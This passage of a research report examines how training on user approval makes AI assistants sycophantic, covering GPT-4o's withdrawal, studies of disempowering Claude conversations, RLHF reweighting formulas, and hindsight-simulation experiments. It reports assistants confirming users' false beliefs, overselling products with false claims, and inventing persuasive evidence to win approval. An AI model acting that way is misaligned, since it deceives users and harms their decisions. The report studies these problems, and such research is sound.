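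The thumbs reward is unlikely to be the whole cause, because the March version was already sycophantic. OpenAI's first statement also described thumbs ratings as a regular part of training, so it is unclear how much the new reward added. The episode is consistent with the idea that training on approval produces flattery, and with the controlled evidence that users often favour agreement, but it does not measure the effect.

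It is stronger evidence about testing, because the A/B test favoured a model that OpenAI withdrew within days. Approval and return visits did not reveal the fault, and return visits are a particularly doubtful sign of benefit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although people who are already struggling may also use it more.

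Users also disagreed with each other about the update. People in the A/B test liked it, but the most vocal users hated it. The vocal users may have been unusual, or flattery that is pleasant in one answer may become irritating over many.

### Protests when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model as an option for paying users. It permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that some users had wanted more time to move creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

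Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for things such as work. Some people complained mainly about losing the choice, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) used a larger collection and classed about 15% of the posts with an identifiable theme as accounts of using GPT-4o. It classed a similar share as judgements of OpenAI's response and trustworthiness.

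These protesters had used GPT-4o in their own lives, often for months, so they knew more about it than someone rating a single answer. Their posts are good evidence that some people valued it highly, but weak evidence that it served them better than its successor, which they had used for only a few days. Someone who has built a routine around one model loses something when it disappears, even if the new one is better. People also protested when OpenAI announced the retirement of a later model (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*), so the reaction was not unique to GPT-4o.

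The number of people who felt this way is also uncertain. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their feelings in public. OpenAI said in January 2026 that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share understates the model's appeal because it was no longer the default. Even so, 0.1% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025 would be 800,000. In October 2026, a Chinese news report, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, described campaigners still asking OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that others could run it.

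*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. The study ran 14 scripted emotional conversations with GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models, and an automated judge scored the replies out of 10. Empathy barely differed, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). Users may still have noticed a real change, because the study tested a smaller version of GPT-5 and a judge that gives every model nearly 9 for empathy may miss differences that people notice.

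### Approval of potentially disempowering conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own or their actions conflict with their values.

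For example, someone deciding whether to leave a job could end up with false beliefs about which other jobs would suit them (reality distortion). They could also start to prioritize job titles over the creative work they actually care about (value judgement distortion), or send a cover letter written by Claude that misrepresents their motives (action distortion).

A transcript rarely shows a person's values or what they did next, so the researchers measured "disempowerment potential", or whether a conversation is the kind that could have these effects. A small Claude model first removed conversations where the effects were unlikely, such as coding help. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For example, if a user suspects a rare disease from common symptoms, a reply that mentions other explanations and recommends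 a doctor rates as none, while one that simply confirms the diagnosis rates as severe.

To compare user approval, the researchers applied the same ratings to a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table combines these results with the rates of severe cases that Anthropic's summary gives for the main sample.

| Kind of distortion | Example of a severe case | Frequency of severe cases | Approval when potential was moderate or severe | Approval when the distortion appeared to have taken effect |
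|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement | The user relies on Claude for moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases were rare, and the risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for severe reality distortion would amount to about 76,000 such conversations.

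The higher approval does not necessarily mean that users preferred worse help. They usually asked for what they got, with questions such as "what should I do?", and may have liked getting a definite answer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a real wish to defer. Nobody rated an alternative reply to the same message. A less disempowering reply might have been a refusal or a question about the user's own values, which some people would reasonably find less helpful.

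The drop in approval after people seemed to have acted is the closest thing to a hindsight rating in these records. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote that they regretted it or that "it wasn't me". But the classifier used such expressions of regret to identify these cases, so the lower ratings are partly a result of the method. The drop shows that people who voice regret also tend to give poor ratings, but not how often people who act on Claude's advice come to regret it.

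Reality distortion is the exception that matters most for training. People who had adopted a false belief, and sometimes ended relationships or confronted others because of it, still approved of the conversations. Most still expressed the belief rather than regret. A later opinion corrects an immediate rating only if the person has discovered the mistake by then, which also limits how much training on hindsight can help.

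### A test of Anthropic's preference model

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, their term for a reward model, would favour disempowering answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited such answers and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers selected the reply that the preference model scored highest from groups of increasing size, because choosing from a larger group optimises more strongly for the model's score.

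Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Using it to select replies did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. For comparison, the researchers simulated one selector that always chose a disempowering reply when one was available and another that always avoided such replies.

The preference model did not reproduce the approval seen in the thumbs data, but it gave no protection either. This suggests a developer can train a reward model that does not simply copy what users like, though the test covered only one model and used artificial prompts. The automated grader also sometimes gave similar replies different labels, or treated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best".

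### What people say they want and what they rate highly

A developer worried about thumbs ratings could ask people about their priorities instead. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares people's stated priorities with their ratings of answers in PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. The participants were paid crowdworkers, not ordinary users of one product, but they wrote their own prompts. Before starting, they rated how important it was to them that an AI be factual, helpful, safe, creative and so on. In each conversation, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from 21 models.

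The researchers estimated how much each feature of an answer counted with an equation of this form:

score = conversation effect + sum of (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect

The conversation effect accounts for everything shared by answers to the same message, including the participant's mood and how generously they score. Each weight is therefore based on comparisons between answers to the same person's question.

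Length had the largest weight, although none of the survey questions were about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher, with the other features held constant. Relevance to the prompt added 3.69 points, and lists and headings added 1.93, while refusals and disclaimers lowered the score by 2.14. When people later compared two answers from the same model, length still added 1.84 points.

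This does not prove that people reward padding, since the median answer had only 57 words and a longer one may have contained something useful. Length also made answers seem more factual and informative to people, but the researchers did not check whether the longer answers were more accurate.

The match between people's stated priorities and their scores depended on how the researchers measured each quality. They first used features they could count in the text, such as numbers and capitalised words for factual content. People who said a quality mattered more to them did not clearly give its countable feature more weight. The average change was 0.09 points, with a confidence interval from -0.08 to 0.25.

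Chen and colleagues then measured each model's perceived qualities by calculating how factual, creative or safe other participants had found it. People who gave a quality higher priority did score models with a better reputation for it more highly, with an average change of 0.93 points. The effect disappeared when the researchers matched priorities with the wrong qualities, so people were not just rewarding models that everyone liked.

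People's stated priorities are therefore informative about the qualities they perceive in answers. A person who asks for factual answers tends to give higher scores to answers from models that seem factual. Training on those scores could make an assistant more accurate or only make it sound more accurate, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

Specific requests were more useful for predicting how much length would affect someone's scores. People who asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight later. Personal information still did little to help predict which of two answers someone would score higher. A model using the same weights for everyone ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly, and the best addition of personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points. A more flexible model without personal information raised it by 1.11 points. People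 differed in stable ways, but about six conversations per person were too few to estimate those differences well.

### Missing ratings, unseen outcomes and inferred harm

Users of a deployed assistant choose whether to rate its answers, whereas PRISM's participants had to score every answer. This choice can distort comparisons even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with practical conversations and 80% with emotional ones, and 2% of users normally leave a rating. If satisfied users are twice as likely to rate emotional conversations, 89% of the ratings for those conversations will be positive, compared with 80% for practical ones, even though users are equally satisfied with both. Anthropic warns that its rated conversations probably over-represent both very good and very bad experiences.

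The same problem affects trends. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in Claude's rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have changed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or may have had fewer simple failures to report as the models improved.

Outcomes are even harder to recover. Someone who sends a message the assistant drafted and loses a friend may never return to say so. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they would miss a complaint made in a later one. They found signs that reality distortion had taken effect in 0.048% of conversations and action distortion in 0.018%, and they consider these figures likely underestimates. Good outcomes also go unrecorded, so it is impossible to tell whether confident advice usually helped.

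Inferring harm from text produces both false positives and false negatives. Claude's severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because rating everything "mild" would pass in every case that a human had not called severe. Small error rates also matter when the harm is rare. A rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations, and a classifier that wrongly flagged one in 2,000 harmless conversations would account for about 750 of those 1,140.

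Developers could reduce some of these problems with the A/B tests they already run. If they assign versions of an assistant at random, they can survey a sample of users from each group a few weeks later, including users who never rated a response, and ask what they did with the advice and how it turned out.

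## Why training on ratings can enlarge a small bias

Ratings favour agreement in some conversations but not others, and often only slightly. Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically when training turns such a slight preference into a markedly more sycophantic assistant. This section first explains how training responds to a given set of scores, then how raters' bias gets into those scores.

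### How training reweights answers

RLHF weighs reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model, called the base model here. Making an answer more likely costs more the further its probability rises above the original value. At the best balance, the quantity

reward - (1/β) × log(new probability / old probability)

is the same for every answer, because otherwise shifting some probability from one answer to another would improve the total. Rearranging gives

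new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

where β is optimisation pressure and Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over the base model's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In one of the researchers' example prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can, which is wrong. Suppose the base model agrees with the user 40% of the time, and that agreeing answers get a reward of 1 and corrections get 0. At β = 1, each agreeing answer has a weight of exp(1), or 2.72, and each correction has a weight of 1. Multiplying each weight by its frequency gives 0.4 × 2.72 = 1.09 for agreement and 0.6 for corrections, so the trained model agrees 1.09/1.69 of the time, or about 64%. At β = 2, the weight of an agreeing answer is 7.39 and agreement rises to about 83%.

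For any behaviour, the exact change is

change = covariance(behaviour, exp(β × reward)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the base model's answers. So a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated, among the answers the base model already gives, with the weight. If the behaviour is simply agreeing or not, and the base model agrees with probability p, this becomes

change = p(1 - p) × (average weight of agreeing answers - average weight of corrections) / Z

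In the example, 0.4 × 0.6 × 1.72 / 1.69 gives the increase of 24 percentage points.

The factor p(1 - p) is largest when the base model agrees half the time and close to zero when it almost always or almost never agrees. If the base model agrees only once in 1,000 answers, agreement rises to 0.27% at β = 1 and 0.73% at β = 2. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is effectively protected. But the protection holds only when β is moderate, because training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor however rarely the base model agrees. At β = 10, the same model would agree 96% of the time.

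### How raters' bias enters the scores

A reward gap between agreement and correction can come only from comparisons in which a rater sees one answer of each kind. For these mixed pairs, Shapira and colleagues measure bias as the average log-odds of a rater choosing the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and data is unlimited, the average reward gap equals this bias. The gap of 1 in the muscle example corresponds to raters who choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time.

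If raters have the same preference in every mixed pair, training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by the raters' odds of choosing the agreeing answer, raised to the power β. A large β can therefore enlarge a small bias. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 53% of the time, which is odds of 1.13 to 1. If the model agreed 40% of the time before training, it agrees 43% of the time afterward at β = 1 and 69% at β = 10.

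Pressure of that size is not unusual. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty weight of 0.02, which corresponds to β = 50. However, a limited training run may not reach the optimum that the formula describes.

Raters can prefer agreeing answers in most comparisons without the learned reward favoring agreement on average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mild and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so blatant that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose the agreeing answer over the correction in 54% of pairs. But the average log-odds are slightly negative (-0.09) because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins, so the learned reward would on average count against agreement.

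Balancing a dataset politically doesn't remove the bias either, because the bias is toward whatever the user believes. Raters could reward agreement with both supporters and opponents of gun control, and the reward model would learn to reward it in both cases.

Real preference data contain some of this bias. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyzed Anthropic's comparisons and found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive of 23 features for which answer raters preferred, although raters also rewarded truthfulness. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analyzed three datasets and found that preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. The pressure to agree therefore seems concentrated in particular kinds of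 conversation.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two sources for the bias. Raters may like an answer that supports the user even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the user's mistaken belief and reward the answer that agrees with it. If the second source matters much, training should make assistants more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers. The researchers did not test this conjecture.

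Raters' temporary states could also introduce bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional validation. In their illustration, 20% of judgements come from raters in this state, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. This raises the overall preference for that answer from 50% to 53%, a reward gap of about 0.12.

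Hiring more raters would not remove this shift, because it is in one direction and so does not average out. Raters who share an employer and a workload may also make similar judgements. If 1,000 raters worked in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a way to test it, and the evidence of strain they cite comes mostly from content moderation, not from people comparing answers.

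### Picking the best of N answers

Choosing the highest-scoring of N answers from the base model has a similar effect to training. In the muscle example, a correction is chosen only if all N answers are corrections, which happens with probability 0.6^N. The rate of agreement therefore rises from 40% with one answer to 64% with two and 87% with four.

If U is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, selecting the highest-scoring of N sampled answers multiplies that answer's probability by N × U^(N-1). With N = 16, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes about 3.3 times as likely, while a median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Sycophancy increases if answers that agree with the user are overrepresented near the top of the scores. Unlike training, selection uses only the order of the scores, so a consistent gap of 0.01 has the same effect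 as a gap of 1.

### Rare high scores

The average scores of the two kinds of answer determine whether agreement rises or falls under weak pressure, but a few answers with very high scores can determine it under strong pressure, because exp(β × reward) grows so quickly.

Suppose that 5% of the corrections in the example are so well explained that they score 3, while the rest still score 0. Corrections now average 0.15, compared with 1 for agreeing answers. At β = 1, agreement still rises from 40% to 48%. At β = 2, each excellent correction has a weight of 403, and agreement falls to 19%. Similarly, a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can make a model more sycophantic even though corrections score better on average. A developer who measures only average scores, or tests only under weak pressure, could therefore expect the wrong result.

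*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that penalizing a model for moving away from the base model can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that errors become rarer only slowly as their size grows. The model can then earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models measured in the paper appeared to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty does work.

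### Tests on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions in which the user either suggested an answer or challenged the assistant's first one. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, half with instructions to support the user and half with instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

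The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?" The researchers then split the prompts by which kind of answer scored higher and applied best-of-N selection to a separate language model. As the theory predicts, increasing N raised sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and lowered it on the others.

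The result also means that the reward models scored correction higher on most prompts, so stronger optimisation would make a model more accurate on those. The 30% to 40% figure is uncertain because the instruction to support the user may have produced more encouraging answers, and the researchers did not control for tone or length. Also, not every prompt contains a mistake. In one, the question is "What is your favorite color?" and the user suggests blue.

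*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that five other reward models switched to a user's wrong answer on 12% to 87% of the questions they otherwise judged correctly, depending on the model and the set of questions.

### How much sycophancy comes from preference training

According to the formula, optimisation can enlarge a tendency in the base model but can't create one. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured how strong the tendency towards sycophancy already is in base models. They ran three sycophancy tests on each of three open models, using the copies its developers had released after each stage of training.

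Before preference training, models that had learned only from text and example answers already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did afterward. Preference training raised the score by an average of 4.2 percentage points in four of the nine comparisons and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five.

This is strong evidence against treating raters as the main cause of sycophancy in these models, but it does not contradict the theory. If the reward favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others, the overall score can rise or fall. Yang and colleagues also found that, in all three model families, the answers chosen by raters or automated judges activated the models' internal representation of sycophancy more than the rejected answers did. Stronger training pressure might have made this tendency more apparent.

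There are other reasons not to apply the result directly to commercial assistants. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters. Many of their example answers came from larger models that had undergone preference training, so earlier raters may have influenced those answers indirectly.

Training on verifiable rewards did not reliably help either. One model, OLMo 3, agreed with users' stated opinions 82% of the time after preference training and 94% after a further stage of training on verifiable rewards.

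### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

If the problem is a reward gap, a developer can subtract something from the score of each answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above the base model's level:

penalty = (1/β) × log(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of corrections)

or zero if this is negative. In the original muscle example, the average weights are exp(β) and 1, so the penalty is 1 at any β, exactly the reward gap. Both kinds of answer then score 0, and the model goes on agreeing 40% of the time.

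The penalty equals the gap only because all answers of the same kind had the same score. With the 5% of excellent corrections, the average gap is 0.85, but the required penalty is 0.33 at β = 1. At β = 2, no penalty is required because agreement falls without one.

Of all the models that agree no more often than the base model, this penalty produces the one closest to the ordinary RLHF model. It leaves the relative probabilities of different corrections unchanged, so the model still learns which corrections people find clearest. But it doesn't reduce the sycophancy already in the base model, which may be most of it, on Yang and colleagues' evidence. A larger penalty would reduce that too. With a penalty of 2 at β = 1, agreement in the muscle example would fall to about 20%.

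The derivation assumes a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons, a training algorithm that finds the exact optimum, and a reliable way to detect agreement. It also assumes the developer knows which prompts contain a false belief. A developer who knows this can often reward the correct answer directly instead of using the penalty.

Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training. In the closest test they cite, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a small classifier to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity and subtracted its output from the reward. They asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes telling it that the user liked or disliked the poem. Without training the language model, they then used each reward to choose the best of up to 32 answers. Choosing by the ordinary reward made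 the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely, while choosing by the penalised reward made it do so less.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, did train models on answers chosen with a sycophancy penalty. Their reward was a weighted sum of rubric scores, and the weights they first estimated from AI feedback favoured sycophancy. After they penalised it, the trained models' answers depended substantially less on users' stated opinions, including on topics left out of training. Their grader compared each answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, so it could detect sycophancy without knowing whether the user was right.

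Penalising one bias can also cause another problem. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised long answers, their model wrote shorter ones but became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Similarly, a model penalised for agreement might instead earn approval through praise. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting reward or preference biases, and none had enough evidence to rule out such side effects. They recommend checking several biases in the answers a model gives after optimisation, because scores on a fixed set of test answers cannot reveal them.

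### When the user is right

If the developer can't tell true beliefs from false ones and penalises all agreement, the assistant will agree less often with people who are right. Suppose the base model agrees with correct users 90% of the time and agreement again earns a reward of 1. At β = 2, training without the penalty would raise this to 98.5%, while a penalty of 1 would keep it at 90%. If the reward model had scored agreement and disagreement equally on these prompts, the same penalty would cut agreement to 55%.

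Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a large side effect of this kind with a different method. They trained models on pairs of answers that rewarded keeping a correct answer when a user objected without evidence. On fact-checking questions, a Llama model became 32.9 percentage points less likely to abandon a correct answer. But it became 53.7 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when given a reference note with the evidence, and 48.9 points less likely when the user presented the same evidence as their own view.

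Training on both skills together worked better for that model. On the same questions, the model gave in to unsupported objections 26.4 points less often than before training and became slightly better at using evidence. Combined training was less reliable elsewhere, and for another model, Qwen3, it failed to improve both skills on three of the four question sets.

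## Training experiments that compare ratings with outcomes

Researchers can test how a training signal affects users by training the same model on two different signals and measuring how users fare with each version. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with shopping assistants in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). They trained some versions on ratings customers gave at the end of the conversation, and others on ratings customers gave after learning how the purchase turned out. The customers in training were AI simulations, and people tried only the finished assistants.

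### Why an immediate rating rewards optimism

The value of advice about which television to buy depends on what the customer buys and whether it suits her. She rates the advice at the end of the conversation, before she has bought anything, so her rating depends on a prediction based mostly on what the assistant told her. The assistant can therefore earn a higher rating either by helping her choose a better television or by raising her expectations of whichever one she chooses.

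Collecting the rating after the television arrives removes most of the reward for raising expectations. The conversation still affects the rating, but mainly through the purchase it led to.

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and exposing people to bad ones raises ethical problems. Liang and colleagues therefore use what they call a world model to simulate what happens after the purchase, and the rater sees the simulated outcome before giving a rating. The world model must not receive the assistant's claims, so that the assistant cannot improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating.

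Hindsight simulation removes an incentive to mislead the rater, but the assistant can still learn the world model's mistakes. If the world model wrongly predicted that every customer loves a large screen, the assistant would learn to recommend large screens.

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far ahead the simulation has to run. They count each later step for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If the simulation stops after N steps, the consequences it leaves out can change the comparison between two answers by at most

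γ^(N+1) × (highest reward - lowest reward) / (1 - γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 after 20 steps and less than 0.05 after 50. The result covers only consequences after the simulation stops, so it does not limit the error from a simulator that predicts the wrong consequences.

### The shopping task

Each customer wants one product, such as a television, and has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. The store offers three options, each with a price and eight features, and its records sometimes leave a feature unspecified. The assistant can see all the records, but the customer has to ask the assistant about them. The customer then buys one of the options or nothing.

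Liang and colleagues score the result with a measure they call true utility:

- -1 if the product does not meet the requirement
- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid

In one example, option A costs $1,860 and has 8K resolution, option B costs $1,010 and its resolution is unspecified, and option C costs $1,438 and has 8K. If B lacks 8K, buying C scores 1, buying A scores 0.77 (1,438/1,860), and buying B scores -1. An assistant trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. An assistant trained with hindsight recommended C.

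With the same prices, an immediate rating can favour the false answer. Suppose 30% of televisions with no stated resolution have 8K. A customer who buys C on honest advice can expect a score of 0.91, a little below 1 because B might have been a cheaper suitable choice. A customer who believes the false claim about B expects a score of 1, although the true average for that purchase is 0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4. The false answer therefore gets the higher rating if customers rate by what they expect (1 against 0.91), but the lower one if they rate by what happens (-0.4 against 0.91).

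The assistants were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the rater and the world model. The simulated customer talked to the assistant in two stores and picked the better service. Liang and colleagues used the resulting 10,000 comparisons to train the assistants in two ways. One was to train a reward model and then optimise the assistant against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. The other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on the comparisons without a reward model.

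### Satisfaction rose while utility fell

As training on immediate ratings continued, customers' satisfaction rose but their utility fell. With training on hindsight ratings, both rose. The table gives the final figures for Llama-2-7B's simulated customers, with satisfaction rescaled to between -1 and 1.

| Training signal and method | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings, PPO | 0.97 | -0.71 |
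| Hindsight ratings, PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Immediate ratings, DPO | 0.95 | -0.51 |
| Hindsight ratings, DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of -0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their one requirement. They would have been better off buying nothing, but they were almost perfectly satisfied.

The assistants trained on immediate ratings exaggerated good features and left out bad ones. In one case, no option had 8K resolution, but the assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did. The assistant trained with hindsight admitted that none did. Such admissions may explain why satisfaction was so much lower with hindsight training, since customers who hear that no option suits them don't buy anything.

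Liang and colleagues also replaced the large world model with the assistant's own, much weaker model. With PPO, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than with immediate ratings. This supports their claim that a simulator can be useful without being very accurate, at least where the main question is whether a product has a feature. In two other tasks, recommending restaurants and online courses, training on immediate ratings again raised satisfaction and lowered utility.

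### Tests with people

Two hundred people then tried Llama-3-8B assistants trained with DPO. Each person was assigned one of two versions and one of 10 shopping scenarios, which specified a requirement to meet. They chose whether to ask about the feature, ask about the price or make a decision, and saw replies that the assistant had written beforehand. They rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, which gave a regret rate.

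| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Unlike the simulated customers, people gave these two assistants almost the same immediate ratings, even though one served them better. Their ratings of the better assistant correlated with their utility, while their ratings of the other showed no significant correlation.

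The study had 200 participants, but everyone with the same scenario and assistant saw the same prepared replies, so the comparison depends on how each assistant happened to answer in 10 scenarios. The hindsight version did consistently better across them, however. Participants also weren't spending their own money on a television they would keep.

Since no human ratings went into the training, the experiment relies on the simulated customers behaving like people. Liang and colleagues checked this in another 10 scenarios, each with 30 participants. The AI's preferred store matched the majority's choice in all 10, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. With only 10 scenarios, the true rate of agreement with the majority could still be as low as about 75%, and the majority's choice doesn't show how much individuals differ.

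The hindsight in the human study was also limited. People who bought nothing were given no further information, so they could not lower their rating of an assistant that had talked them out of a suitable product. Buyers could also not realize that they had paid too much. In one example, a hindsight-trained assistant told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them too. A customer who learned only that the racks were adjustable would have been content. These limits may partly explain why utility stayed well below 1, though some customers may also have had no suitable option.

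These experiments measured utility but never used it as the reward. They show that hindsight ratings were a better training signal than immediate ones, but not how either compares with training on utility itself. Outcomes were also unusually easy to simulate and recognise, because whether a television has 8K is a clear-cut fact. Hindsight ratings help less when people do not discover the mistake, as with the Claude users who still held false beliefs.

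### Effects outside the shop

Liang and colleagues also tested the Llama-3-8B assistants on tasks unrelated to shopping. On the hallucination tasks in TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark, the original model scored 44% on average, the one trained on immediate ratings 43%, and the one trained with hindsight 50%. The hindsight model refused 71% of requests for private email addresses, compared with 62% for the original and 58% for the model trained on immediate ratings.

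The effect on sycophancy was small. On a measure of how much answers shift with the user's stated preference, the original model scored 68.5%, the version trained on immediate ratings 70.0% and the version trained with hindsight 66.7%. HaluEval tests whether a model can detect made-up information in answers to questions. The original model's accuracy was 57%, compared with 50% for the immediate version, which is no better than guessing, and 58% for the hindsight version.

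Learning to oversell televisions seems to have made the model somewhat less truthful generally, while hindsight training avoided this and sometimes helped. The models were small and the changes mostly modest, so the results may not hold for a large assistant with far more varied training.

### An earlier experiment and its flaws

Researchers often cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) as evidence that training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing. In it, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained one model to pick between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. They used models of human judgement to reward the first. They rewarded the second for passing the two easiest tests for each program, because evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

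Human evaluators then judged the answers without knowing whether each came from before or after training. They had 3 minutes to judge each answer to a question and 10 minutes for each program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers produced after training, although the share of correct answers barely changed. On questions the models got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41% to 47% of the earlier answers and 65% to 70% of the later ones. For programs that were wrong both times, the share accepted rose from 30% to 48%.

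The trained model invented more persuasive evidence, including statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing that convinced an evaluator of a wrong answer. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, correctness improved and the remaining errors misled evaluators far less often.

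Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code, described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The training program had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer, and the reward model did not see the passage at all. The model being trained could therefore seldom learn to answer correctly, and the training strongly favored answers that sounded correct.

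Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with the full passages and a newer Llama model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain came from restoring the missing text. But even with the cut passages, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so another of their changes, perhaps the newer model, must explain why the original decline disappeared.

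The critics did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming experiment, where the code had cut about a third of the prompts. They accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute this evidence for how strongly that incentive affects ordinary RLHF. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators can't check a long passage in the time they have.

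Wen and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence about well-run training, in which the rater usually has the relevant text, but better evidence about raters who cannot check an answer. The reward model without the passage could not check answers, much like a customer who cannot look up a television's resolution.

### Tutors that learn from students' success

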